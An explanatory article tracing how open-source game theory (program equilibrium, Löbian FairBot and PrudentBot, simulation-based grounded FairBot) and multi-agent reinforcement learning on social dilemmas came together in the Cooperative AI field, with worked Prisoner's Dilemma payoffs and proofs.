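# How source-code game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning came together in Cooperative AI

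## Two lines of research on cooperation between artificial agents

Cooperative AI is a research field that aims to help people, machines and organisations find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and first agenda. Seven of the paper's eight authors listed an affiliation with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

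Researchers were studying cooperation between artificial agents along two lines before the name Cooperative AI came into use. The first, open-source game theory, studies games whose players are programs that can read each other's source code before acting. A related question is what an agent should do when it knows that another agent reasons as it does. This work consists mostly of definitions and proofs. In the second line, multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers learn about cooperation through experiments. They train several agents by reward in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. The 2020 agenda put both lines under one heading.

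### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example in both lines is a game with two players and two moves. Two people each own a cap, and each would rather have the other's. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to give the cap away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells this story beside the more famous one, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess. Suppose that a cap is worth 0.5 to its owner and 1.5 to the other person, and count gains and losses from the position in which nobody trades. Giving is cooperation, keeping is defection, and the payoffs are those that Dafoe and colleagues use in their agenda:

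| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Row's payoff comes first in each cell. Players may also choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that a player cooperates and *q* the probability that the other player does, with each choosing independently. Weighting the four outcomes by their probabilities gives the player's expected payoff:

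1·*pq* − 0.5·*p*(1 − *q*) + 1.5·(1 − *p*)*q* + 0·(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = −0.5*p* + 1.5*q*

The terms in *pq* cancel, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by half a point and raises the other player's by one and a half. The terms cancel because the highest and lowest payoffs have the same sum as the middle two (1.5 − 0.5 = 1 + 0). A Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't require these sums to be equal. It requires only that lone defection give a player the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and lone cooperation.

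A player controls *p* but not *q*, and raising *p* lowers its payoff whatever *q* is. Both players therefore defect by setting *p* to zero and get nothing, though each would have got 1 if both had cooperated. The two payoffs add up to *p* + *q*, so joint welfare rises when either player cooperates more, even though each has reason not to. Howard (1988) points out in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that defection is also the cautious choice, because a defector gets at least 0, while a cooperator may get −0.5.

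Cooperation is hard to achieve in a single round because the players have no earlier moves to respond to and no later round in which to punish a defection. Repeating the game can make cooperation stable if the players do not know how many rounds they will play. If they know the number in advance, both defect in the last round, as they would in a single-round game. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

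### Equilibria, learners and decisions

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as mutual defection is, and a game can have several. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. With the Stanford Encyclopedia's payoffs, each gets 4 if both hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Game theorists call the problem of which one the players settle on equilibrium selection. As Dafoe and colleagues observe, each strategy in an equilibrium is a best response to the others, which amounts to a correct prediction of what the others will do. The definition doesn't explain where that prediction comes from, and this matters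 for both lines of research. A program could get it by reading the other player's code, or an agent could learn it through long experience of play.

A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward for their results, and adjusts itself to take well-rewarded actions more often. It does not need to be given the payoff table. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, describe agents at DeepMind that learned this way over many thousands of games. Learning is harder when several learners share an environment, because each one's rewards depend on the behaviour of others who are also changing. Cooperation is a particular problem because, under the payoff formula, a learner gains half a point for every unit by which it lowers *p*, whatever the other does. Two learners that each adjust *p* to increase their own payoff therefore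 both move towards mutual defection in the single-round game. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (2023) reports that, in general, individual rewards are easier to learn from in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, but that these games have many poor equilibria.

Decision theory is the theory of how an agent should choose, including what it should infer when another agent reasons as it does. Causal decision theorists hold that only the effects of an action count. The other player's move is not an effect of one's own, so they recommend defection. Evidential decision theorists also count what an action reveals. If the other player makes the same choice as oneself with probability *r*, a cooperator can expect −0.5 + 1.5*r* and a defector 1.5(1 − *r*), so cooperation does better once *r* exceeds two thirds. Against an exact replica,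 cooperation yields 1 and defection 0. Causal decision theorists reply that one cannot influence the replica's move, and that defecting against a replica that cooperated would have earned half a point more. The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem, in which a chooser can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute is unsettled and each view still has committed defenders.

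### Programs that read programs, before and at MIRI

Anatol Rapoport put forward the argument from similarity in 1966. He argued that if both players are fully rational and know it, they will reach the same conclusion, so each should pick the move that is better when both make it. Douglas Hofstadter later called this way of choosing superrationality.

Howard replaced the people with computer programs so that he could examine the argument without settling questions of free will and backwards causation. Each program receives the other's text as data before it moves. Howard credits the idea to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's whole text) written on their foreheads. Binmore regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Howard printed a short BASIC program that recognises an exact copy of itself, and proposed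 that such a program cooperate with its copies and defect against all other programs. He imagined a tournament in which five such programs and five unconditional defectors all play one another once. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1, so each defector scores 9 and each self-recogniser scores 13.

As his paper went to press, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 article. Work in economics continued with Canning (1992), whose *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* analysed games between algorithms that are common knowledge to both players. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" in a paper of that title. It means a set of programs, each given the others' code, such that no player gains by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz was motivated by the software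 agents that had begun to act for people in internet markets, of which eBay's bidding proxies were a simple example.

In April 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley concerned with the risks of advanced AI, held the workshop at which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues developed the results in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their programs search for proofs about each other instead of checking whether their source code matches, so two programs can cooperate without being copies. This is called Löbian cooperation, after Löb's theorem in logic. The work was inspired by decision theory, in particular by alternatives to the causal and evidential theories that philosophers had proposed for Newcomb's problem. Barasz and colleagues credit Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz with the self-recognising program, and list further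 results on program equilibrium by Fortnow, by Kalai and co-authors, and by Peters and Szentes, none of which came from MIRI.

Even the 2014 work was only partly MIRI's own. The workshop version, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), lists MIRI as the affiliation of only two of its six authors, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The others worked at Google, the University of California at Berkeley and two smaller companies. The paper attributes the first proof that two such programs cooperate to an unpublished 2012 draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

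Later authors sometimes left out the earliest work. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which extends the proof-based approach to programs with limited resources, names Tennenholtz as the first to study the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma, though his work came twenty years after McAfee's. "MIRI-derived" fairly describes the work on proofs and its link to decision theory, but it is wrong for open-source game theory as a whole.

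### Who was working on what by 2019

DeepMind's researchers had a different objection to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the classic game a player cooperates or defects by choosing a single move, but in life either may take a long and difficult course of action. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore studied games in which agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave learning agents an aversion to unequal outcomes. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) is a self-described manifesto for multi-agent intelligence research, based on the hypothesis that competition and cooperation can supply agents with a natural sequence of new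 things to learn.

Four of the agenda's eight authors, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo, Kevin McKee and Thore Graepel, had also helped write the 2018 paper. None of the eight had worked on the 2014 papers on Löbian cooperation. The agenda's lead author, Allan Dafoe, came from outside both lines of research. He worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The title page dates the agenda's first draft to August 2019.

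The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) became interested in cooperation because of its concern with s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* argues that some of the largest s-risks involve agents that cause suffering deliberately, and that designing advanced AI systems to be more cooperative is a promising remedy. Jesse Clifton wrote CLR's research agenda on cooperation and conflict, which appeared around the turn of 2019 to 2020, most of a year before the DeepMind-led agenda. When Dafoe and colleagues published, CLR's plans for 2021 already included building a field around bargaining between artificial learners, with tools from both game theory and multi-agent reinforcement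 learning.

### What would count as a merger

The two lines had limited contact before 2020. LaVictoire and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop on multi-agent interaction at AAAI-14, a general AI conference, according to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022). Appearing at the same conference doesn't mean working on the same subject, but several kinds of evidence could show that the two lines have moved closer than that.

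Citations are the easiest to count. Dafoe and colleagues used them to compare fields. They sorted multi-agent papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", then checked which kinds of situation each field cited. Around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. A similar count could show whether people who train agents cite theorems about readable programs, and whether the theorists cite the experiments. Someone would also have to read the citing papers, since an author can list a paper in a survey of related work without using it.

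Shared funding is limited evidence that the two lines of research came together. The agenda led to a foundation with 15 million dollars, according to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary by Dafoe's own centre, but a foundation can pay for theorems and experiments by researchers who never read one another's work. Teaching the two lines together requires more thought, because someone has to decide what the same student should learn from each and in what order. How much a course shows about the connection depends largely on whether it uses ideas from program equilibrium to explain what trained agents do or only covers each topic in a separate week.

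Joint papers would be even better evidence if the work needed both kinds of expertise, as it would in a study that trained agents to play against opponents whose code they can read. An overview in which each group wrote its own section would not meet that condition.

The most demanding test of whether the two lines have come together is whether they share a single theory. Dafoe and colleagues list the lack of "a unified theory and vocabulary" among the obstacles to conversation between the many areas they want to connect. For these two lines, such a theory would have to state when agents trained by reward will cooperate in the ways the theorems show are possible for programs that read each other. But Dafoe and colleagues also describe a research field as a bet about where productive conversations lie, and by that lower standard a few good joint papers and a workshop that both sides attend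 would count as success.

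## The case for cooperation between programs that can read each other

Game theorists developed their standard concepts for players who cannot see how the others decide. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that people have only partial access to one another's intentions. They read faces and tones of voice, and they use contracts, treaties and audits to make promises credible. But anyone who has a program's code can copy it, inspect it, or run it to see what it does. Researchers in open-source game theory therefore argue that a theory of players who can't read each other leaves out results that programs can reach, including cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

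Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, add that even the standard theory depends on some openness between players. A Nash equilibrium requires players to predict each other correctly, and in a single-round game those predictions may come from a discussion or a mediator. Players who understand each other that well could often also reveal commitments, and so do better than the equilibrium. The argument applies best to institutions and software, which can change their own rules and show others the change. It is weaker where players can predict a move but can't check a conditional promise, because knowing that someone will defect takes less insight than knowing what would make them cooperate.

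### Programs that recognise their copies

Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. In his setup, each player submits a program, and a computer runs both. Tennenholtz's program, like Howard's self-recogniser, cooperates if the two submitted texts are identical and otherwise defects.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 1. If one player submits a different program, the texts differ, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Cooperation works in a single round and doesn't require the players to trust each other. Tennenholtz extended the construction to other games, where it can support a wide range of outcomes.

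The program's weakness is that it tests for identical text, although behaviour is what matters. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. If one programmer adds a comment or uses a different programming language, two CliqueBots that follow the same rule will defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones deserve cooperation, and the program would still defect against any suitable partner missing from the list.

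If each program chose its move by running the other, neither would ever finish, because each run would start another.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues had their programs look for proofs instead. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for these proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can prove facts about what programs do. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

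It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and the other is looking for the same thing, so one might expect both searches to fail. They in fact cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "Peano Arithmetic can prove φ". Löb's theorem is then:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then Peano Arithmetic proves φ.

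The formula □φ → φ means that if φ is provable in Peano Arithmetic, then φ is true. Löb's theorem shows that Peano Arithmetic can prove this formula only when it can also prove φ itself, even though we trust that whatever it proves is true.

Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof has four steps:

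1. The programs' definitions give □A → B and □B → A, because each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, both A and B are true. In symbols, □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. Peano Arithmetic can carry out the first three steps itself. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".

Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

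Löb's theorem depends on a sentence that refers to itself, in this case "If Peano Arithmetic can prove this sentence, then both FairBots cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. Peano Arithmetic can then prove that the sentence has a proof, and combining the two gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate. By the third step above, they do cooperate. This reasoning shows that if the sentence is provable, both FairBots cooperate. Since that is the sentence itself, the reasoning proves the sentence, and both FairBots cooperate.

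The same argument doesn't establish mutual defection, because FairBot looks only for a proof that the other program cooperates, and defects if it finds none. The two programs don't need identical text. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and FairBots that use different formal systems can too, if the systems have enough in common.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 1 when it could have earned 1.5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by staying mild when it could mutate and make the host much sicker, yet nobody would repay the virus by infecting their friends.

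PrudentBot corrects the fault by adding a condition. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the added condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it is unexploitable.

The added proof requires a slightly stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

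No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best choice against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, though they don't expect such an opponent to arise naturally. They also say their results don't yet mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because their model assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and the computations might be intractably long.

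### Programs with limited time

FairBot in its original form cannot run on a real computer, because it may have to search through proofs of any length. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, addressed this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which became a journal article in 2019. His version of FairBot searches only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's original theorem doesn't cover this program, because the proof that the theorem guarantees might be longer than *k* characters.

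Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Suppose a proof system can show, for every *k*, that a statement *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. Then the system can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold, provided *f*(*k*) grows fast enough. If the system encodes proofs efficiently, *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*.

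The logarithm appears because one general proof of fixed length covers all large values of *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* mainly requires writing out *k*, which takes roughly log *k* characters. Since *k* grows much faster than log *k*, the proof eventually fits within the limit of *k* characters. Critch took *p*(*k*) to be "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy" and concluded that two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough. None of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked about this case had at first given the right answer with a valid argument.

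Critch then extended the result to programs that are not copies. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, searching up to a length limit that increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if their limits and code differ. This answers much of the complaint about fragility, although both programmers must still choose a rule of this kind.

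The theorem gives no figure for "large enough". Levine lists as an open problem the task of choosing a specific proof system, showing that it meets the theorem's conditions, and calculating the limit above which two copies cooperate. The size of the limit matters because a program that searches for a proof by trying every possible string in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, included computation time in the game by reducing payoffs according to how much of it programs use.

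Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order in which the programs search for proofs. If each program tries the known proof of mutual cooperation first, both can stop in a fraction of a second. The researchers conjecture that two such programs could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer. They also acknowledge a trade-off between speed and the variety of opponents a program can handle, since a stored proof is quick to check but helps only with opponents it fits.

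More recent work has made the proofs easier to produce and check. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specified a concrete proof system and wrote the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Levine, their software can automatically write cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Some of their results still depend on an open question about the length of proofs. Writing a proof about two known programs also does not show that a program could quickly find one for a new opponent.

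### Programs that defect when they seem likely to cooperate

Critch and colleagues also showed that a designer could easily choose the wrong rule. They compared the version of FairBot with a limit, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two DUPOCs cooperate, but two CUPODs with large limits defect against each other, even though CUPOD appears kinder because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Each CUPOD acts on a proof of defection, so the Löbian argument applies with defection in place of cooperation.

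Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, and about 95 per cent predicted defection. The two results support the claim that intuitions about human players are a poor guide to programs that can read each other. They also weaken the practical case for relying on such programs, because a designer who can't predict what a program will do can't tell whether it is a best response to the other player's program. Critch and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the outcomes of these games before assuming that designers will reach an equilibrium.

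They list ten open problems, one of which is what happens when a DUPOC plays a CUPOD, each a program of about five lines. They conjecture that the DUPOC would defect and the CUPOD would cooperate. A symmetry argument doesn't establish this, because although each program looks like the other with the two moves exchanged, the proof checker inside them doesn't exchange the moves. Four years later, Duclaux and colleagues resolved the problem with what they call a transposition argument.

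Critch and colleagues also argue that before a human organisation opens its inner workings to another, it should adopt a policy of cooperating when it has good evidence that the other will cooperate. If both cooperate only because they know too little to predict defection, greater openness could make each confident that the other will defect, and both would then defect.

The results don't depend on certainty. Critch and colleagues also analyse a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. For *q* of at least one half and a large enough limit, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. If *q* is 0.9, both cooperate at least 80 per cent of the time.

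### Running the other program

All of these programs must be able to derive an opponent's behaviour from its code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) points out that this may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. Critch and colleagues see a possible benefit in this requirement. DUPOC cooperates only with programs whose cooperation it can verify, which gives other designers a reason to write code that is easy to check. This incentive is useful only if the designers can build a checkable program that does the job, and those who need a large neural network may not be able to.

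Even small programs have been difficult to analyse. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), code analysis was so fragile in a 2013 tournament of the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to run their opponents' code instead of analysing it. Researchers have also begun to test language models as players, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

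Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way for programs to simulate each other without looping forever. His program, which later papers call the *e*-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability *e*. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against its own code and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but each has probability *e* of ending the chain. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate with certainty. The chain has 1/*e* runs on average, or ten if *e* is 0.1.

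The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma show why an opponent should cooperate too. Suppose that the opponent cooperates with probability *p* when it plays this program. It cannot tell a simulation from the real game, because it receives the same code in both, so it cooperates with probability *p* in the simulation as well. The grounded FairBot therefore cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. The opponent loses half a point for its own cooperation and gains one and a half from the other's, which gives it

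−0.5*p* + 1.5[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] = 1.5*e* + *p*(1 − 1.5*e*).

If *e* is below two thirds, the opponent's payoff rises with *p*, so its best choice is to always cooperate. When *e* is 0.1, an opponent gets 1 by always cooperating and 0.15 by always defecting. This holds for every opponent program that finishes running, since each cooperates with some probability *p*. Two grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

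Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Like tit for tat, it can lose a little to a defector, on average 0.5*e*. A smaller *e* reduces this loss but makes the chains of simulation longer. When *e* is 0.01, the average loss is 0.005 and the average chain has 100 runs.

The table gives each program's average payoff against four opponents. The proof-based programs have enough time to find the proofs they need, and the rewritten copy follows the same rule in different code.

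| Program | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| FairBot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| *e*-grounded FairBot | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5*e* |

Programs that use proofs can also cooperate with programs that use simulation, so two designers who choose different methods can still get the benefits of cooperation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that a grounded FairBot, which uses simulation, and a proof-based FairBot form a cooperative equilibrium. The grounded program either cooperates outright or copies the proof-based program's action, so a proof that the proof-based program cooperates would also prove that the grounded program does. The proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that the grounded program cooperates. By Löb's theorem, it follows that both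 programs cooperate.

MIRI's researchers also moved from proofs to methods based on probabilistic prediction. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, an online post about this change, describes the loss of Löbian cooperation as one drawback. A possible replacement was NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. The post notes that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. If the margin is *e*, an opponent can cooperate with probability 1 − *e*, receive certain cooperation in return, and earn 0.5*e* more than it would by always cooperating. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem because it copies the opponent's move most of the time, so it cooperates less whenever the opponent does.

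Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − *e*, each run starts 2 − 2*e* new runs on average. When *e* is below one half, that is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The programs use the list to decide how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place, and simulate one another only in earlier rounds. If they store results instead of repeating simulations, the expected running time is finite. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could limit it to.

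They also show that programs limited to simulation cannot always do this without shared random numbers. In one of their examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Two pirates can prevent this by hiring lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9, but a single lawyer has no effect on a defector. Suppose one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. The other two programs can detect this in their simulations, but they draw their random numbers separately, so they often fail to hire lawyers in the same game. Whatever punishment they use, the defecting pirate averages more than 10 pieces. Simulation is a practical substitute for proof in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can't support every outcome that CliqueBot's exact comparison can.

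### Playing against a copy

A grounded FairBot with a small *e* nearly always makes the same move as its opponent, so playing against it is much like playing a copy of oneself. Against an exact copy, causal decision theorists recommend defection, while evidential decision theorists, who also consider what a choice reveals, recommend cooperation.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI proposed in 2017, also recommends cooperation, but for a different reason. Its supporters treat a decision as the output of a procedure that may be running in more than one place. Two exact copies run the same procedure, so the choice is between both cooperating and both defecting. The theory can differ from evidential decision theory when two players tend to act alike without reasoning alike, perhaps because they had similar upbringings. An evidential decision theorist may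 treat that correlation as a reason to cooperate, while a functional decision theorist would need the two decisions to come from the same reasoning.

Critch used FairBot to argue against the causal view. He imagined two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms, printing their moves at the same moment. Neither move affects the other, so by causal reasoning each program would do better to print "defect". But no program can gain by defecting while FairBot cooperates, because that outcome is logically impossible.

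A causal decision theorist can accept all the theorems about program equilibrium and still reject this argument. The person who submits a program affects the opponent's move, because the opponent's program reads the submitted code before it acts. Submitting FairBot can therefore be the best choice even if a choice is judged only by its effects. The disagreement is about an agent that is already running and must choose a move after the other agent has read its code, or an agent that has a copy but never had a chance to commit.

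Superrationality leads to the same choice as functional decision theory when the players are exact copies. Hofstadter thought that cooperation was justified as long as the players knew they were similarly able reasoners, a claim that Barasz and colleagues call controversial. Ken Binmore objected to players assuming that their opponents reason as they do. He thought that a rational player should also be able to deal with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit those who play badly. PrudentBot partly meets this demand. It examines its opponent's code instead of assuming that the opponent is similar, cooperates with programs that pass its tests, and exploits CooperateBot.

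## The case for cooperation that agents learn by training

PrudentBot can examine FairBot because both are short, handwritten programs. The most capable AI systems, by contrast, are large neural networks that developers train, and nobody can tell from a network's code what it will do. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning therefore argue that agents must be able to learn cooperation from experience. They also want to measure cooperation in environments where it takes skill, and with partners the agents have not met. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) expect learning agents to take an active part in human society, and warn of disastrous results if the agents' learning algorithms do not lead to reciprocity.

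Much of this research starts with agents that each learn from their own reward. A developer who controls every agent could instead reward them all for the group's total, but Hughes and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on this: the total may be private, some agents may learn to be lazy while others earn the shared reward, and agents that learn from a group reward become fitted to the partners they trained with. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, add that joint training is impossible when different developers have to build their agents separately.

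### Why independent learners defect

A gradient learner calculates how its payoff changes with its own behaviour, then adjusts that behaviour slightly in the direction that raises the payoff. In the cap-trading game, the gradient of a player's payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating is always −0.5, so every step lowers that probability.

Suppose that both players start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating and that each step is a tenth of the gradient. Each player then lowers its probability by 0.05 per step. Its payoff rises by 0.025 from its own change and falls by 0.075 from the other player's. After ten steps neither cooperates, and both payoffs have fallen from 0.5 to 0. Neither learner gets a signal that it is making a mistake, because cooperating less does raise its payoff as long as the other player's behaviour stays the same.

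Repeating the game adds equilibria in which both players cooperate, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Foerster and colleagues report that independent learners with random starting strategies learn to defect with high probability even in an endlessly repeated game. Researchers have tried to change this result by altering the game, the agents' rewards and the learning rule.

### Cooperation that takes many steps

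Leibo and colleagues built two simple video games in which agents had to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. Each agent can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each possible action, and treated the other agent as part of its surroundings. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often in versions where apples grew back slowly and removed rivals stayed out for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful.

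Leibo and colleagues then checked whether the game was a social dilemma. They took the peaceful agents from the plentiful versions as cooperators and the aggressive agents from the scarce versions as defectors, matched them against one another, and used the average rewards to fill in a two-by-two payoff table. Let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *S* for cooperating alone and *T* for defecting alone. A game is a sequential social dilemma if its table meets these conditions:

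- *R* > *P* and *R* > *S*.
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so that mutual cooperation is better than taking turns at exploiting each other.
- *T* > *R*, which gives players a motive of greed, or *P* > *S*, which gives them a motive of fear, or both.

Most of the dilemmas the researchers found in Gathering had both motives, which makes them Prisoner's Dilemmas. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both are nearby. This game also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, along with other types of dilemma. Agents hunted together more when the researchers raised the bonus for a joint capture or let the second wolf be farther away and still count toward one.

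Larger networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. In Gathering, defecting means aiming a beam at a moving rival, which is harder to learn than picking apples, so the added capacity helps defectors. In Wolfpack, hunting together is the harder skill. A payoff table leaves out how hard each strategy is to learn, so the same change can have opposite effects in two games with the same kind of table.

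This supports the claim that single-move games omit something important. Critics can also object that a researcher could make a training method look cooperative or selfish by choosing the right game. Leibo and colleagues treat the dependence on the game as a finding about social dilemmas, and argue that anyone who models a real dilemma should ask which of the two games it resembles. That reply is fair for research that aims to describe behaviour, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants agents that cooperate reliably, since the developer may not know which kind of situation the agents will meet.

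### Rewards that penalise inequality

Hughes and colleagues changed the agents' rewards. They borrowed a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes in both directions. In a group of *N* players, player *i* receives

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0),

where *r* is the ordinary reward and each sum runs over the other players. The α term penalises being behind, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The β term penalises being ahead, which they compare to guilt.

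In the cap-trading game, a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player gets −0.5. The difference is 2, so the guilt term lowers the defector's payoff to 1.5 − 2β. If β is greater than 0.25, this is less than the 1 it would get by cooperating, so it no longer gains by exploiting a cooperator. But the α term lowers the lone cooperator's payoff to −0.5 − 2α, which is still worse than the 0 for mutual defection, so a player who expects the other to defect will defect too. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore becomes a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria and cooperation is the better one.

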